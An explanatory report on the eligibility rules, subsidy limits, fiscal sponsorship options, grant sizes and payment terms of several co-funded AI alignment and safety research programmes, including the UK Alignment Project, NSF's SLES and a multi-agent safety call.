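A poorly funded national research agency does not in itself disqualify a country's institutes, because the definition requires eligibility, not a record of past awards. A university whose national agency funds ten projects a year meets the definition as easily as a German university does.

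The test works badly where no agency exists, or where the agency funds only some institutions. If the education ministry pays universities directly and nobody awards competitive grants, a university cannot show that it is eligible for them. If an agency funds only state institutions, a private university fails the definition even if its research is excellent.

These institutes could try to apply as non-profits, since AISI accepts equivalent legal forms under local law. That should work for most private universities and independent institutes. It suits state universities created by an act of parliament less well, because they may never have needed to register as charities. They would have to persuade AISI that their founding law gives them a status equivalent to a non-profit's.

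AISI did not say publicly whether a university that met neither definition was eligible. It took questions only during the first two weeks of the call and did not reply to individual emails, so such a university might have had to apply without knowing.

The definition probably excluded few institutions outright. An institute in a country with a weak research system was more likely to fail the financial check, or to lack the money to cover its costs up front, since the grant was normally paid in arrears.

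### What the coalition offers companies

Each funder in the Alignment Project decides separately what to fund, so two eligible applicants may have very different chances. Each can score full applications by its own criteria, and only some funders accept companies. A company that applied had no way to tell how many funders would consider it.

Universities and non-profits typically get a grant, which they don't repay. UK AISI told companies that they might instead get venture capital, which a private funder invests in return for a share of the business. For example, an investor who pays £400,000 for 10% of a start-up values it at £4 million and expects it to become worth more.

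This seems reasonable for a company that plans to sell a product, such as software that monitors AI agents. It is a poor fit for a company that wants to publish a free set of tests or prove a theorem about training methods, because the investor would earn no return. Such a company is formally eligible but needs one of the coalition's grant-makers to be willing and legally able to pay it.

The choice of funder can also affect publication. AISI expected government grants and venture capital to come with different conditions, and advised applicants to clarify them before releasing results. Grant recipients own the intellectual property they create, but the Alignment Project receives a free worldwide licence to use it and can pass that licence on to others. A start-up whose main asset is its code might worry about who else could use it, while a university may not mind.

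AISI had not settled all of this when the call opened. Two weeks later, it was still promising to share details such as when investors would make their offers.

### The £315,000 subsidy limit

Public money for companies also has to comply with British subsidy law. UK AISI told applicants that an organisation classed as an "enterprise" must not have received more than £315,000 in certain public grants over the last three financial years.

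The law allows larger grants, but a British public authority that subsidises a business normally has to meet several requirements. Section 36 of the *Subsidy Control Act 2022* exempts small subsidies, called "minimal financial assistance", from most of them, as long as the business's total under the exemption stays within £315,000. *Minimal Financial Assistance*, guidance from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, explains that these subsidies are low-risk because they have little effect on competition and trade.

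The total includes the new grant and covers the current financial year so far and the two full years before it. Under this exemption alone, a start-up with no previous subsidies could therefore receive at most £315,000. AISI's wording mentions only money that a company has already received, so such a start-up might have expected that it could win the full £1 million.

For example, a start-up that received £200,000 under the exemption in May 2024 and won an Alignment Project grant in November 2025 could take only another £115,000 under the exemption. British financial years for this purpose end on 31 March, so the £200,000 would count until 1 April 2027. Help in kind counts at its cash value, so computing credits from a public authority would use up some of the allowance.

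Whether the limit applies depends more on what an organisation does than on its legal form. A person or group is an enterprise only to the extent that it offers goods or services on a market. A university doing fundamental research is not an enterprise, according to AISI, but a research body that sells AI models may be. A non-profit laboratory that charges AI companies to test their models could be subject to the limit for that testing but not for unrelated theoretical work.

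Start-ups that belong to a larger group are the most likely to reach the limit unexpectedly. Scottish Enterprise's *Minimal Financial Assistance guidance for companies* warns that the limit can apply to a whole group under common ownership or control. A three-person alignment company could therefore have no allowance left because a sister company took a grant for something else.

Foreign companies are not automatically exempt from UK subsidy rules. *Subsidy control rules*, a UK government guide for public authorities, says a payment can count as a subsidy if it has a genuine effect on trade or investment between the UK and another country. A start-up in Nairobi that sells nothing in Britain might fall outside the rules. A large American software company would probably be covered, but it may have received few British subsidies and so have most of its allowance left.

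A public funder can use other legal routes to exceed the limit, and Scottish Enterprise says it aims to do so where possible. One route, in place since January 2023, is a simplified procedure for research and innovation subsidies. The law firm TLT reported in *UK Subsidy Control* that the government planned a revised version for autumn 2026. AISI told applicants in one answer that the limit was a firm condition, but said in another that an enterprise over the limit "may be" ineligible, so it is unclear whether AISI would have used another route.

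Investment from a private fund does not count towards the allowance, because the Act applies to subsidies from public authorities. A British start-up that needs £600,000 may therefore find selling shares more realistic than seeking a public grant. It is less clear whether private money that AISI pays out counts.

### New funders, and money reserved for Canadians

When the Alignment Project opened with £15 million, its British public funders were AISI, ARIA and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main research funder. Canada's AI Safety Institute contributed through CIFAR. The private backers were Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund. Amazon offered up to £5 million in computing credits. The UK government invited others to join with grants, computing or venture capital.

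By February 2026, when UK AISI announced the first grants, six more funders had joined: OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. They raised the total by £12 million, to £27 million. OpenAI accounted for £5.6 million of the increase. AISI did not say how much each of the other five contributed.

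Applications for the first round had closed five months earlier, so the new money could not have affected who applied. Because AISI has not published a full breakdown of the £27 million, outsiders can't tell how much of it could go to companies or to universities in a particular country.

Canada reserved its contribution for Canadian research (Davidson, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, 2025). The money went to four projects, two at the University of Toronto and two at the University of Alberta (Brooks, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, 2026). The projects use game theory, statistics and physics to study questions such as how to estimate the chance of very rare failures in language models.

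The projects belong to both the Alignment Project and CIFAR's own AI safety research programme. Three of the four project leaders already held Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which CIFAR supports, so the money reserved within this international call mostly went to people CIFAR already knew. They may still have been good choices, since CIFAR appoints strong researchers to its chairs.

Canadian applicants could compete for CIFAR's reserved money and for money from any other funder able to pay them. LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, is one of the Alignment Project's grantees, but its project is not among the four that CIFAR lists, so another funder seems to have paid for it. A Brazilian university could compete only for money from other funders able to pay it.

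It is unclear whether Australia did the same. When AISI and the UK government announced the Australian contribution, neither gave its size or said whether it came with a condition on location. Australia's AI Safety Institute says its aims include the safe development of AI "in Australia's interests", which could justify funding good alignment research anywhere. If Australia did reserve its money, in the first round it could have gone only to Australians who had already applied.

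### The multi-agent safety call

The multi-agent call of June 2026 was also open worldwide. All applicants had to meet the same eligibility conditions. Which funder would pay for a project was decided separately, and that funder could add its own conditions. For instance, Schmidt Sciences' cap on overheads applies only to the projects it funds.

The Cooperative AI Foundation lists four kinds of eligible applicant:

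- universities and research institutions, including those outside the United States
- other non-profit research organisations or agencies
- groups of universities and other non-profits
- universities or other non-profits in partnership with companies

A company could take part only through the last of these, and a non-profit had to lead. These rules are stricter than some of the funders need. Google DeepMind could lawfully pay another company, and so could an American foundation willing to do the extra checks. Under the Alignment Project's approach, a start-up could at least have competed for those funders' money, but the multi-agent call excluded it even if one of them would have liked its proposal.

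Foreign universities and non-profits could lead projects and receive the money directly if they had 501(c)(3) status or an equivalent. Schmidt Sciences, which managed the call, normally relies on NGOSource, an American service that checks whether a foreign organisation is comparable to a US public charity. A new check can take up to 90 days. Schmidt Sciences pays for the check and any renewals during the project, but does not accept determinations from anyone other than NGOSource.

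This test is slower than AISI's but fairer to universities in countries without a research agency, because NGOSource assesses the organisation itself, whether or not its government awards research grants. The drawback is that eligibility depends on an American definition of a charity. A university that has never dealt with an American foundation may need weeks to assemble the paperwork, and the funders warned that slow replies could delay the project.

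The call did not limit where team members could be, but US sanctions restricted work in some countries. Foreign winners could also be subject to US tax rules if they spent the money in the United States, for example to attend a conference. Schmidt Sciences suggested paying for such trips from other sources where possible.

In one respect, the call's terms were easier for companies than the Alignment Project's. Schmidt Sciences usually makes its awards as gifts and does not seek ownership of the results, so a company that joined a university's project had less reason to worry about who would own its code. The company would still depend on the university for its share of the money, because the funders prefer to pay one host, which then passes funds to its partners.

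The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* invited "researchers worldwide" to apply. Universities outside North America and Europe noticed the call. Technion in Israel, for example, advertised it to its own researchers in *Schmidt Sciences* (2026). The funders planned to announce the winners in autumn 2026.

### The AI Safety Fund and AISI's systemic grants

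The AI Safety Fund's donors include four AI companies, the Packard Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran the fund until 2025. That year the institute announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over. The four companies founded the forum, so the fund's manager is now less independent of them.

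The fund's 2024 call for cybersecurity research was open to companies with a social mission. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of the fund's grants. Four are universities, including Toronto. The others include non-profits such as FAR.AI and SecureBio, and at least two companies, Nemesys Insights in the United States and Faculty AI in London.

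Faculty AI could not have led a proposal in the multi-agent call, even though Google helps fund both that call and the AI Safety Fund. The difference probably reflects the programmes' aims more than any legal obstacle. The AI Safety Fund supported practical tests of dangerous capabilities, which companies can do well, while the multi-agent call was for research that markets would not pay for.

None of the 11 recipients is a university outside North America and Europe. With so few grants, this is only weak evidence that such a university could not have applied.

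The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the Systemic AI Safety Grants with UKRI to fund work on protecting hospitals, courts, transport and other parts of society from AI-related failures. Most of this work is not alignment research, although a few projects came close, including one at Oxford on how AI systems should handle hard choices. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports applications from universities, businesses and non-profits "across the UK and internationally".

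The winners were much less international. All 20 projects had a British organisation named first, and only two had foreign partners. McGill University and Mila, a Canadian AI institute, joined a project with Oxford, and Queensland University of Technology joined one with Southampton and University College London. Either the programme required a British lead, or foreign applicants without a British partner did badly. In both cases, it made sense for a foreign university to find a British partner before applying.

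British companies did better. Newton's Tree, which works on AI in healthcare, won a grant without a university partner, and other firms took part in joint projects. Like SLES, the programme kept its funding largely within its own country, but it was far more open to companies.

### A private pool limited to the United States

Some philanthropies, like governments, restrict grants by country. Humanity AI, a group of ten American philanthropies, has a $10 million programme to help communities shape how AI affects education, work and culture. The programme does not fund alignment research, and its *Open Call for Proposals* excludes work that is mainly research and does not advance community leadership and action.

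Its location rule is tighter than NSF's in one respect, because the communities the project focuses on must be in the United States, as well as the applicant. The lead organisation needs 501(c)(3) status, and an individual needs a fiscal sponsor or a similar intermediary. A workers' charity in Detroit could apply to help local warehouse staff challenge AI surveillance, but not to help warehouse staff in Manila do the same.

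American law would let the philanthropies fund the Manila project if they did the required checks, so excluding it is a choice. That choice is defensible for a programme about American communities, but it would be harder to defend for alignment research, which is useful wherever it is done. Even so, a joint alignment fund with private money will not necessarily be open to applicants worldwide.

### Four applicants compared

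American universities have the widest choice of alignment funds. NSF's rule protected them from foreign competition in SLES, which British universities could enter only as another organisation's partner. The Alignment Project also classes American universities as academic institutions because NSF generally funds them. American non-profit laboratories with 501(c)(3) status are in nearly as good a position.

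A UK start-up's best options are the AI Safety Fund, which has given a grant to a British company, and the two AISI programmes, though the subsidy limit may restrict what it can receive from them. The table shows whether each applicant could lead a proposal. Where a programme's formal rule is unclear, the answer is based on who has won its grants.

| Programme | US university | US non-profit laboratory | University outside North America and Europe | UK start-up |
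|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLES | Yes | Yes, if it does research or education | No; could join a US-led project with special justification | No; could join a US-led project with special justification |
| Alignment Project | Yes | Yes, if it is a registered non-profit | Yes, if its national research agency can fund it or it is a registered non-profit | Yes, but only some funders take companies; it may get investment instead of a grant, and the subsidy limit may apply |
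| Multi-agent safety call | Yes | Yes, with 501(c)(3) status | Yes, with status equivalent to a US charity | No; could join a project led by a non-profit |
| AI Safety Fund | Yes; three among the 11 recipients | Yes; several among the 11 recipients | Unclear; none among the 11 recipients | Probably; Faculty AI, a London company, won a grant |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Unclear; none among the winners | Unclear; none among the winners | Unclear; Queensland University of Technology took part with British partners | Yes; Newton's Tree won a grant on its own |

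## Applicants without an eligible employer

Co-funded alignment programmes normally sign agreements only with organisations, so an independent researcher with a good proposal may be unable to receive a grant, even in a country where anyone may apply. She needs a host organisation, and some rules also require the host to employ her. Doctoral students often have a university but no employment contract with it. People changing career may have neither a host nor any research to show.

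### Why funders pay organisations

Funders have reason to prefer organisations, which have a payroll, auditable accounts and money that doesn't depend on one person. UK AISI says that if an Alignment Project team cannot finish its work, the funders may end the grant or ask for a partial refund. A university could repay £30,000, but a researcher who had lived on it for six months probably couldn't. An organisation can also find a replacement if the lead applicant falls ill. American foundations have a further reason to avoid individuals, because the IRS must approve their selection procedures for some grants to individuals.

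These reasons are strong for a project with staff and equipment, but weaker for a mathematician who wants six months' salary to work on a proof. There is little spending to audit, and the funder can judge the result by reading it. Many fellowships pay stipends to people like her.

### The Alignment Project's answers to applicants

AISI used "affiliated" to mean that the host employed the lead applicant for the whole grant, so an honorary post or desk space in a department would not have been enough.

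AISI did not plan to reject a promising proposal just because it named a doctoral student as leader. If it shortlisted one, it would tell the team to replace her as leader with a team member employed by the university, so the student would need a supervisor willing to take responsibility for the project. The grant could pay her for her work on the project, but not for a full four-year doctorate. In the Netherlands, where universities employ most of their doctoral students, a student with a long enough contract could have led the project.

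UK AISI has given two different answers about whether independent researchers will be matched with a host organisation, so anyone deciding whether to resign can't be sure of getting one. When asked about unaffiliated researchers willing to leave company jobs, it replied that they were welcome to apply and would "usually be paired with a sponsoring organisation". When asked about teams of one or two people, it said only that researchers "may be matched" with a host, case by case.

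The application form also required applicants to name an organisation, give its registration number and confirm that they had authority to begin the application on its behalf. A person with no organisation could not truthfully do any of this. Yet The Alignment Project's guidance gives "independent researcher" as an example of an applicant's "organisational status".

Pairing solves the problem if the host hires the researcher, because she then has an employment contract and AISI has an organisation to check and pay. If the host pays her as a contractor, she still doesn't meet AISI's definition of affiliation. AISI did not say which arrangement it had in mind or when it would make the match. Its treatment of doctoral students suggests it would have arranged the pairing after shortlisting. That would have left only four weeks before the full application was due, so a researcher who already had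 a willing host was much safer.

She could instead have set up a company and employed herself. The company would have had to pass the financial checks with no trading history and find a funder that accepts companies. She would also have had to pay for setting it up, because the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* excludes incorporation fees and the cost of opening a bank account from the grant.

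Having a host does not help a career changer who lacks a track record. AISI welcomed people "just beginning to explore" alignment, but also warned applicants with no successful work in the field. The two statements are easier to reconcile if AISI mainly wanted established researchers from other disciplines. An economist who has never written about AI can still show that she finishes research projects, which is harder for a software engineer who has never led one.

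AISI asked for up to five relevant outputs from the whole team, and it accepted products and preprints as well as journal articles. The engineer could therefore have listed a testing tool she had built, or applied with a collaborator who had published. She could also have worked as a contractor on someone else's project, since AISI treats contractors' pay as an ordinary staff cost.

### The multi-agent call and NSF

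The multi-agent safety call had clearer rules. The Cooperative AI Foundation advertised it to "independent or academic researchers", and independent researchers could look for a host after winning. The published terms did not require the host to employ them.

However, she had to find the host herself, while AISI offered some chance of finding one for her. That help could determine whether someone in Lagos who knows no non-profits can apply, but it would matter little to a researcher in London or Berkeley who already knows several.

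NSF is the strictest of the three, since an individual can't submit anything without an eligible American organisation. It discourages graduate students from submitting research proposals and advises them to work as research assistants to faculty instead. Some of its divisions offer doctoral dissertation grants, but a faculty member has to apply on the student's behalf.

A fiscal sponsor would not necessarily have made these applicants eligible for SLES. A non-profit that only administered other people's projects might have failed the requirement to be associated with research or education. A research non-profit that also hosted outside teams would have been more likely to qualify, provided it could meet federal accounting and audit rules.

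### How fiscal sponsorship works

Convergence Analysis, an American non-profit that does its own research on AI safety and governance, also fiscally sponsors a handful of outside teams. According to its *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, the process starts with an introductory call about the work, its funding and its start date. Convergence then considers whether the project fits its charitable mission and whether it has the capacity to host the project. It promises an answer within two weeks of the call.

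Convergence looks for projects that will start within six months, spend at least $100,000 a year and have strong funding prospects. This can leave a researcher with neither a host nor funding if the funder wants to see a host first. The multi-agent call avoids this problem because a researcher can approach sponsors after receiving a funding offer.

The researcher and sponsor then sign an agreement that divides the work. Convergence Analysis receives the money, pays the team, keeps the books and handles tax filings. The researcher does the research, recruits people and raises the funds. Some sponsors go further and legally take over the project. Ashgro, an American non-profit that sponsors AI safety projects, generally does this and makes the project's leader its employee, according to its *FAQs*.

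A sponsor can satisfy AISI's employment rule for the Alignment Project by hiring the researcher as an employee for the whole grant period. Convergence pays both employees and contractors, so an applicant would need to ask for an employment contract. Such a contract may be harder to arrange abroad. Ashgro can work with projects in most countries, but an American non-profit may find it simpler to pay somebody in Kenya as a contractor than to run a Kenyan payroll.

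One advantage of an American sponsor for researchers outside the United States is that it meets the multi-agent call's charity test without a new NGOSource check if it already has 501(c)(3) status.

The sponsor can end up owning a researcher's results, because both the Alignment Project and the multi-agent call normally leave intellectual property with the organisation that receives the grant. A researcher who wants to keep developing her code after the grant should get that right written into the sponsorship agreement. She should also ask whether she can take the project to another sponsor, although the funder might have to agree, and AISI might end the grant, as it does when a project leader changes university.

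The sponsor takes on risk too. As the host, it could have to refund money that the project has already spent. Since AISI normally pays in arrears, the sponsor would also have to pay the researcher's salary before being reimbursed. A small non-profit used to receiving grants before spending them might refuse to act as sponsor. If the sponsor became insolvent, the researcher could lose both her job and access to the grant.

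### What a sponsor would cost on a £100,000 grant

Suppose an independent researcher wins £100,000 from the Alignment Project for a one-year study, and Convergence agrees to host it. At about $1.33 to the pound, the grant is worth $133,000, which is above the $100,000 annual minimum. The same grant spread over two years would fall below the minimum, at about $67,000 a year.

Convergence Analysis charges about 7% of what the project spends. On a £100,000 grant, the fee is £7,000 if the whole grant counts as spending, or about £6,500 if it is charged only on the project's other spending. At least £93,000 remains in both cases.

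The researcher may not have to take the fee out of her research budget, because the grant can also cover the host's overheads. The UK AI Security Institute lets a host claim 20% of labour costs without further paperwork. A possible budget would be:

- £75,000 to employ the researcher, including employer taxes and pension contributions, so her salary would be lower
- £15,000 for overheads, at 20% of the labour cost
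- £10,000 for computing and travel

The £15,000 would cover the fee and leave about £8,000 for other overheads, such as office space. AISI's cost rules do not mention sponsorship fees, but they allow overheads for administrative support in finance, HR and law, which is much of what a sponsor provides. If the researcher spent most of the grant on computing, the overhead allowance might not cover the fee, because 20% of labour costs below £35,000 is less than £7,000.

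The sponsor also has to be the host. AISI pays only the host's overheads, so a researcher who joined a university's project through her own sponsor could not charge the sponsor's fee as an overhead.

Other sponsors charge similar amounts on a grant of this size. Ashgro typically takes 5% to 10% of a project's revenue, depending on its size and complexity. Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Rethink Charity* lists that charity's fees as 7% of the first $200,000, 3.5% of the next $800,000 and 2% of anything above that, with a 9% rate for projects that receive less than $50,000.

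| Sponsor | Fee on £100,000 | Fee on £500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence Analysis | About £7,000 | About £35,000 |
| Ashgro | £5,000 to £10,000 | £25,000 to £50,000 |
| Rethink Charity | £7,000 | About £23,000 |

For the multi-agent call, the Cooperative AI Foundation states that overheads on projects funded by Schmidt Sciences must not exceed 10% of the award. If Schmidt counts the sponsor's fee as an overhead, a 10% fee, the top of Ashgro's range, would leave nothing for a partner university's overheads.

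For most researchers, a 7% fee is a reasonable price for avoiding the work of running a charity. Finding a sponsor that will accept them is the bigger obstacle. The Alignment Project's smallest grants are £50,000 (about $67,000), which is below Convergence's annual minimum, even though small solo projects are the kind that need a sponsor. Ashgro may suit these projects better, since it lists an independent technical researcher with a grant as a strong candidate.

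### Fellowships and residencies

People without a track record may do better to start with a programme that pays them to build one. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists several that accept people from outside universities and AI companies. The Astra Fellowship in Berkeley pays $8,400 a month for five months and does not require experience in AI safety. MATS, which matches newcomers with experienced mentors, pays $1,250 a week for 12 weeks and provides a computing budget.

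MATS also runs a residency of six to 24 months for people who want to pursue their own research. It pays at least $155,000 a year, which is more than the entire £100,000 grant in the example, and provides research computing. Residents don't have to find a sponsor, but they must spend at least a third of the residency at an office in London, Berkeley or Washington.

Larkin cites acceptance rates of roughly 3% to 10% at selective full-time fellowships. The Alignment Project funded fewer than 8% of its first-round applications, so a fellowship is not necessarily easier for a career changer to win. But a fellowship can pay for the months of learning that the Alignment Project expected its applicants to have finished.

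### How many independent researchers won grants

There are no published figures on how many independent researchers the co-funded programmes have supported. UK AISI reported that its applications came from 466 institutions, but not how many came from people without an institution. Some independent researchers may have worked on SLES projects as consultants.

Lists of winners can leave out independent researchers, because a grant held through a sponsor may appear under the sponsor's name. Announcements can also make independent researchers seem more common than they are. OpenAI describes the Alignment Project as a fund for "independent" research, but it uses the word to mean research outside the leading AI companies, which includes the work of a Stanford professor.

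## Grant size, length and payment terms

An eligible applicant can still be unable to use a grant because of its length or payment terms. A university may find nobody willing to move for a five-month job, and a small non-profit may not have the cash to pay salaries for three months before the first payment arrives. Funders usually put these terms in cost guidance, answers to applicants or the contract, so applicants may discover them late.

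### How much and for how long

| Programme | Grant size | Length | Overheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLES, foundation projects | Up to $800,000 | Up to three years | No programme limit |
| SLES, synergy projects | $800,001 to $1.5 million | Up to four years | No programme limit |
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million, occasionally more | Generally 6 to 24 months; 4 to 6 months if AISI pays directly | 20% of labour costs, or a sum the host can justify |
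| Multi-agent safety call, tier 1 | Up to $300,000 | One to two years | At most 10% of the award if Schmidt Sciences pays |
| Multi-agent safety call, tier 2 | $300,000 to $1 million | One to two years | At most 10% of the award if Schmidt Sciences pays |

SLES offered the longest grants, but NSF reserved its four-year synergy grants for teams that planned experiments on an actual AI system. It returned synergy proposals without review if they lacked such a plan. Foundation projects also needed a plan to validate their methods through simulation, prototyping and integration with a real system, though that system could be scaled down. Neither grant size therefore suited a mathematician who wanted only to prove theorems about safe training.

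The two later programmes offer shorter grants but more money per year. The largest SLES grant provides $375,000 a year for four years. A two-year grant of £1 million from the Alignment Project provides about $665,000 a year, and the multi-agent call provides at most $500,000 a year. These terms suit projects with large computing bills better than those that mainly need one person to think for a long time.

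Applicants to the Alignment Project got conflicting information about project length. The UK AI Security Institute recommended 4 to 6 months for projects it funded directly, though not as a strict limit, and 6 to 24 months for the rest. Its cost guidance, however, described projects in general as lasting 4 to 6 months. A researcher who read only that guidance might have dropped a two-year idea that another funder in the coalition would have supported. Even someone who read everything could not be sure in August which funder would pay, and therefore which range to plan for.

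### What the average grant hides

The Alignment Project awarded more than £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to UK AISI, or about £450,000 each on average. The same average could come from 60 equal grants or from 24 grants of £1 million and 36 of about £83,000. Grant sizes did vary. CIFAR's four Canadian projects shared at most $1 million, an average of no more than $250,000 each from that source. If the £27 million includes all of Amazon's computing credits, worth up to £5 million, the average in cash falls to about £367,000.

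NSF planned to spend $20 million on about 18 SLES awards, an average of $1.1 million each, which is more than the maximum for a foundation project. Partnerships won many of the awards, so first-round funding averaged only about $727,000 per participating institution, for work lasting up to four years.

Google DeepMind's figure of up to $10 million for the multi-agent call would pay for ten grants of $1 million or 33 of $300,000.

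Overheads also make grants hard to compare. If a university adds 55% to a project's direct costs for buildings and administration, an $800,000 SLES grant leaves about $516,000 for the research. Under Schmidt Sciences' 10% limit, the same sum would leave $720,000. A professor may therefore prefer the smaller of two grants even though her university prefers the larger.

### Starting within weeks

UK AISI planned to notify the Alignment Project's winners between 5 and 19 November 2025. Under the programme's guidance, the host then had two weeks to sign the agreement, and work was supposed to begin within two weeks of signing. A professor with a postdoctoral researcher whose funding was about to run out could easily meet these deadlines, but a new professor with no staff could not, because she would have to advertise a post, hold interviews and wait out the successful candidate's notice period.

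UK AISI was flexible about start dates when applicants complained at a webinar. Teams could include recruitment in their timetable or ask for a later start, such as March 2026. AISI would not reject a strong proposal only because the team still had to hire someone. It would decide case by case whether a project could begin before it had ethics approval.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which funds AISI, sets a firmer limit on delayed starts in its standard contract. The contract covers only the Alignment Project grants that DSIT pays for itself. If work has not begun within three months of the agreed start date, DSIT may suspend, reduce or end the grant, or ask for money back. A team that needs six months to recruit should therefore negotiate a later start date before signing.

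A later start does little to help a five-month project, because few people will leave a secure job or move to another country for five months' pay. These grants therefore mostly suit groups that already employ the right people, which institutions new to alignment do not. Established groups may find a short grant attractive because they can test an idea without committing anyone for years.

### A doctoral student on a two-year grant

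An Alignment Project grant can pay a doctoral student for work on the funded project but does not cover a full four-year doctorate. UK Research and Innovation's minimum stipend for 2025–26 was £20,780, and its standard contribution to fees was about £5,000. The budget below rounds the stipend up to £21,000 and includes an assumed £3,000 a year for computing and travel.

| Cost | Four-year doctorate | Share a two-year grant could cover |
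|---|---|---|
| Stipend | £84,000 | £42,000 |
| University fees | £20,000 | £0 to £10,000 |
| Computing and travel | £12,000 | £6,000 |
| Total | £116,000 | £48,000 to £58,000 |

The fees may not be eligible, because AISI does not list them as an eligible cost and excludes training. Without the fees, this budget is slightly below the £50,000 minimum, so the student would have to be part of a larger project.

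The supervisor would need to find another £58,000 to £68,000. A student needs to know she can afford to finish, so a supervisor might use the grant for somebody already halfway through a doctorate, or combine it with a university scholarship. Both options favour well-funded departments. If AISI paid directly for six months, the grant would cover about £12,000 of the stipend, computing and travel costs, roughly a tenth of the total.

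A four-year SLES grant could have supported a student for most of an American doctorate. The multi-agent call also pays for doctoral students, but for two years at most.

The ban on training costs is hardest on people from other disciplines, and UK AISI makes no exceptions. But grantees can get regular advice from an AISI researcher who knows the field, which may teach an economist more than a machine learning course would.

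### A postdoctoral researcher with one assured year

In the multi-agent call, a two-year post is easy to afford but harder to guarantee. In 2025 the minimum NIH stipend for new postdoctoral researchers in the United States was about $62,000. A professor who offers $65,000, with a further 25% for benefits, might prepare this budget:

| Cost | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $65,000 | $130,000 |
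| Benefits | $16,250 | $32,500 |
| Computing and travel | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Overheads at 10% of the award | $11,250 | $22,500 |
| Total | $112,500 | $225,000 |

The total is well within the lower tier. But Schmidt Sciences pays for long projects through a series of one-year gifts, and the Cooperative AI Foundation warns applicants that later years, which depend partly on progress, "are not assured". The professor can be sure of only $112,500 and may be able to offer only a one-year contract, which would be hard to accept for a candidate who would have to move a family from another country.

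Some universities cannot advertise a two-year post until they have all the money for it. If a university can prove it has such a requirement, Schmidt Sciences will consider paying several years of funding at once for a specific post. A university that is merely cautious, or a non-profit with no reserves, has a weaker claim to this exception, although its researcher faces the same risk.

The overhead limit also costs the host university money. A university that normally charges 55% would expect about $111,000 in overhead on this project's direct costs of $202,500, but it would get $22,500. A rich university can absorb the difference, but a poorer one may tell its professor not to apply.

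### A non-profit that has to pay first

UK AISI normally pays Alignment Project grants monthly in arrears, after the team reports on its milestones. This is a minor inconvenience for a large university, but it could stop a small non-profit from accepting a grant.

Take a three-person laboratory that wins six months of funding from DSIT. Each researcher costs £75,000 a year, including employer taxes and pension contributions.

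| Cost | One month | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Three researchers | £18,750 | £112,500 |
| Overheads at 20% of labour | £3,750 | £22,500 |
| Computing and travel | £2,500 | £15,000 |
| Total | £25,000 | £150,000 |

If the project starts in January, the laboratory pays that month's costs and claims them back by the tenth working day of February. DSIT promises to pay within 30 days of approving a claim, but its contract sets no deadline for approval. If approval takes until the end of February, the money for January may not arrive until the end of March. By then the laboratory will have spent £75,000, half the grant. It might not recover June's costs until the end of August, two months after the project ends.

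Faster claims and approvals would shorten the wait, but a cautious director would want the full £75,000 available. Donations given for other projects may not be usable. The laboratory could borrow, but only with DSIT's written consent, and at 8% a year the interest on £75,000 would be £500 a month. AISI does not list loan interest among its eligible costs.

In exceptional circumstances, UK AISI may agree to one payment in advance, which the funding agreement must specify. If the agreement treats the £75,000 as covering January to March, the laboratory still has to find the money for April to June. If the agreement lets the laboratory hold the advance as a float and settle up at the end, the laboratory can pay the early costs from it and use each reimbursement for later ones.

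Payment in arrears protects taxpayers, but a £75,000 float for a laboratory that has passed the financial checks seems a small risk compared with losing a good project. DSIT could reduce the risk further by paying the float in two parts.

The host also needs a capable finance office to meet the other contract terms. After each of its financial years, it must provide independently audited evidence of how it spent the grant, and it must keep the records for seven years. The grant can cover the auditor's fee for certifying the spending, so the larger burden for a small organisation may be staff time.

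Hosts abroad also have to manage exchange-rate risk. AISI sets budgets in sterling, and DSIT normally pays into a UK bank account but may choose to pay in another currency. If a Chilean university wins £200,000 and the pound falls 5% against the peso, the university has 5% less to spend in Chile. It cannot budget for this risk, because AISI excludes contingency costs.

Companies are eligible for DSIT grants, but the contract also requires funded work to be non-commercial research. A start-up could use a grant to study how models deceive their users, as long as the project did not subsidise its other business, but could not use it to develop monitoring software for sale.

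### Moving university or losing the grant

UK AISI ends an Alignment Project agreement if the researcher moves to another university during the project. This matters much more to a junior researcher on a two-year project than to a tenured professor on a six-month grant, because the junior researcher may get one chance at a permanent job in that time and would have to choose between the job and the grant.

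UK AISI told applicants that it would terminate the agreement if the researcher moved to another organisation, and it gave no exceptions. The standard contract does let a host transfer the agreement if DSIT approves, so a researcher with an offer elsewhere could ask both universities to propose a transfer, but she could not rely on it being approved.

DSIT or the host can also end a project early, for reasons unrelated to the researcher, with 30 working days' notice (about six weeks). DSIT will not cover the cost of dismissing staff, so a non-profit whose employees are entitled to three months' notice would have to pay them for about six weeks after the grant stopped. DSIT can also change the size of the grant or the planned work with reasonable notice, but the host may not change the work unilaterally.

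These terms apply only to projects that DSIT funds. Other members of the coalition may use different contracts, so one researcher's funding might be much less secure than another's, even within the same programme.

### Two studies of grant design

The best-known evidence for long, patient grants comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI funds people instead of specific projects, for five years at a time, and tolerates early failure. The NIH grants had shorter review cycles and were expected to produce results that the scientists had specified in advance.

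The economists weighted the comparison group to resemble the HHMI scientists, then compared how each group's output changed after the HHMI appointments. HHMI support raised the number of papers by about 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by about 96%. The HHMI scientists also produced about 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than anything they had published before. The increase in both highly cited papers and flops suggests that the scientists took bigger risks, which extra money alone would not necessarily explain.

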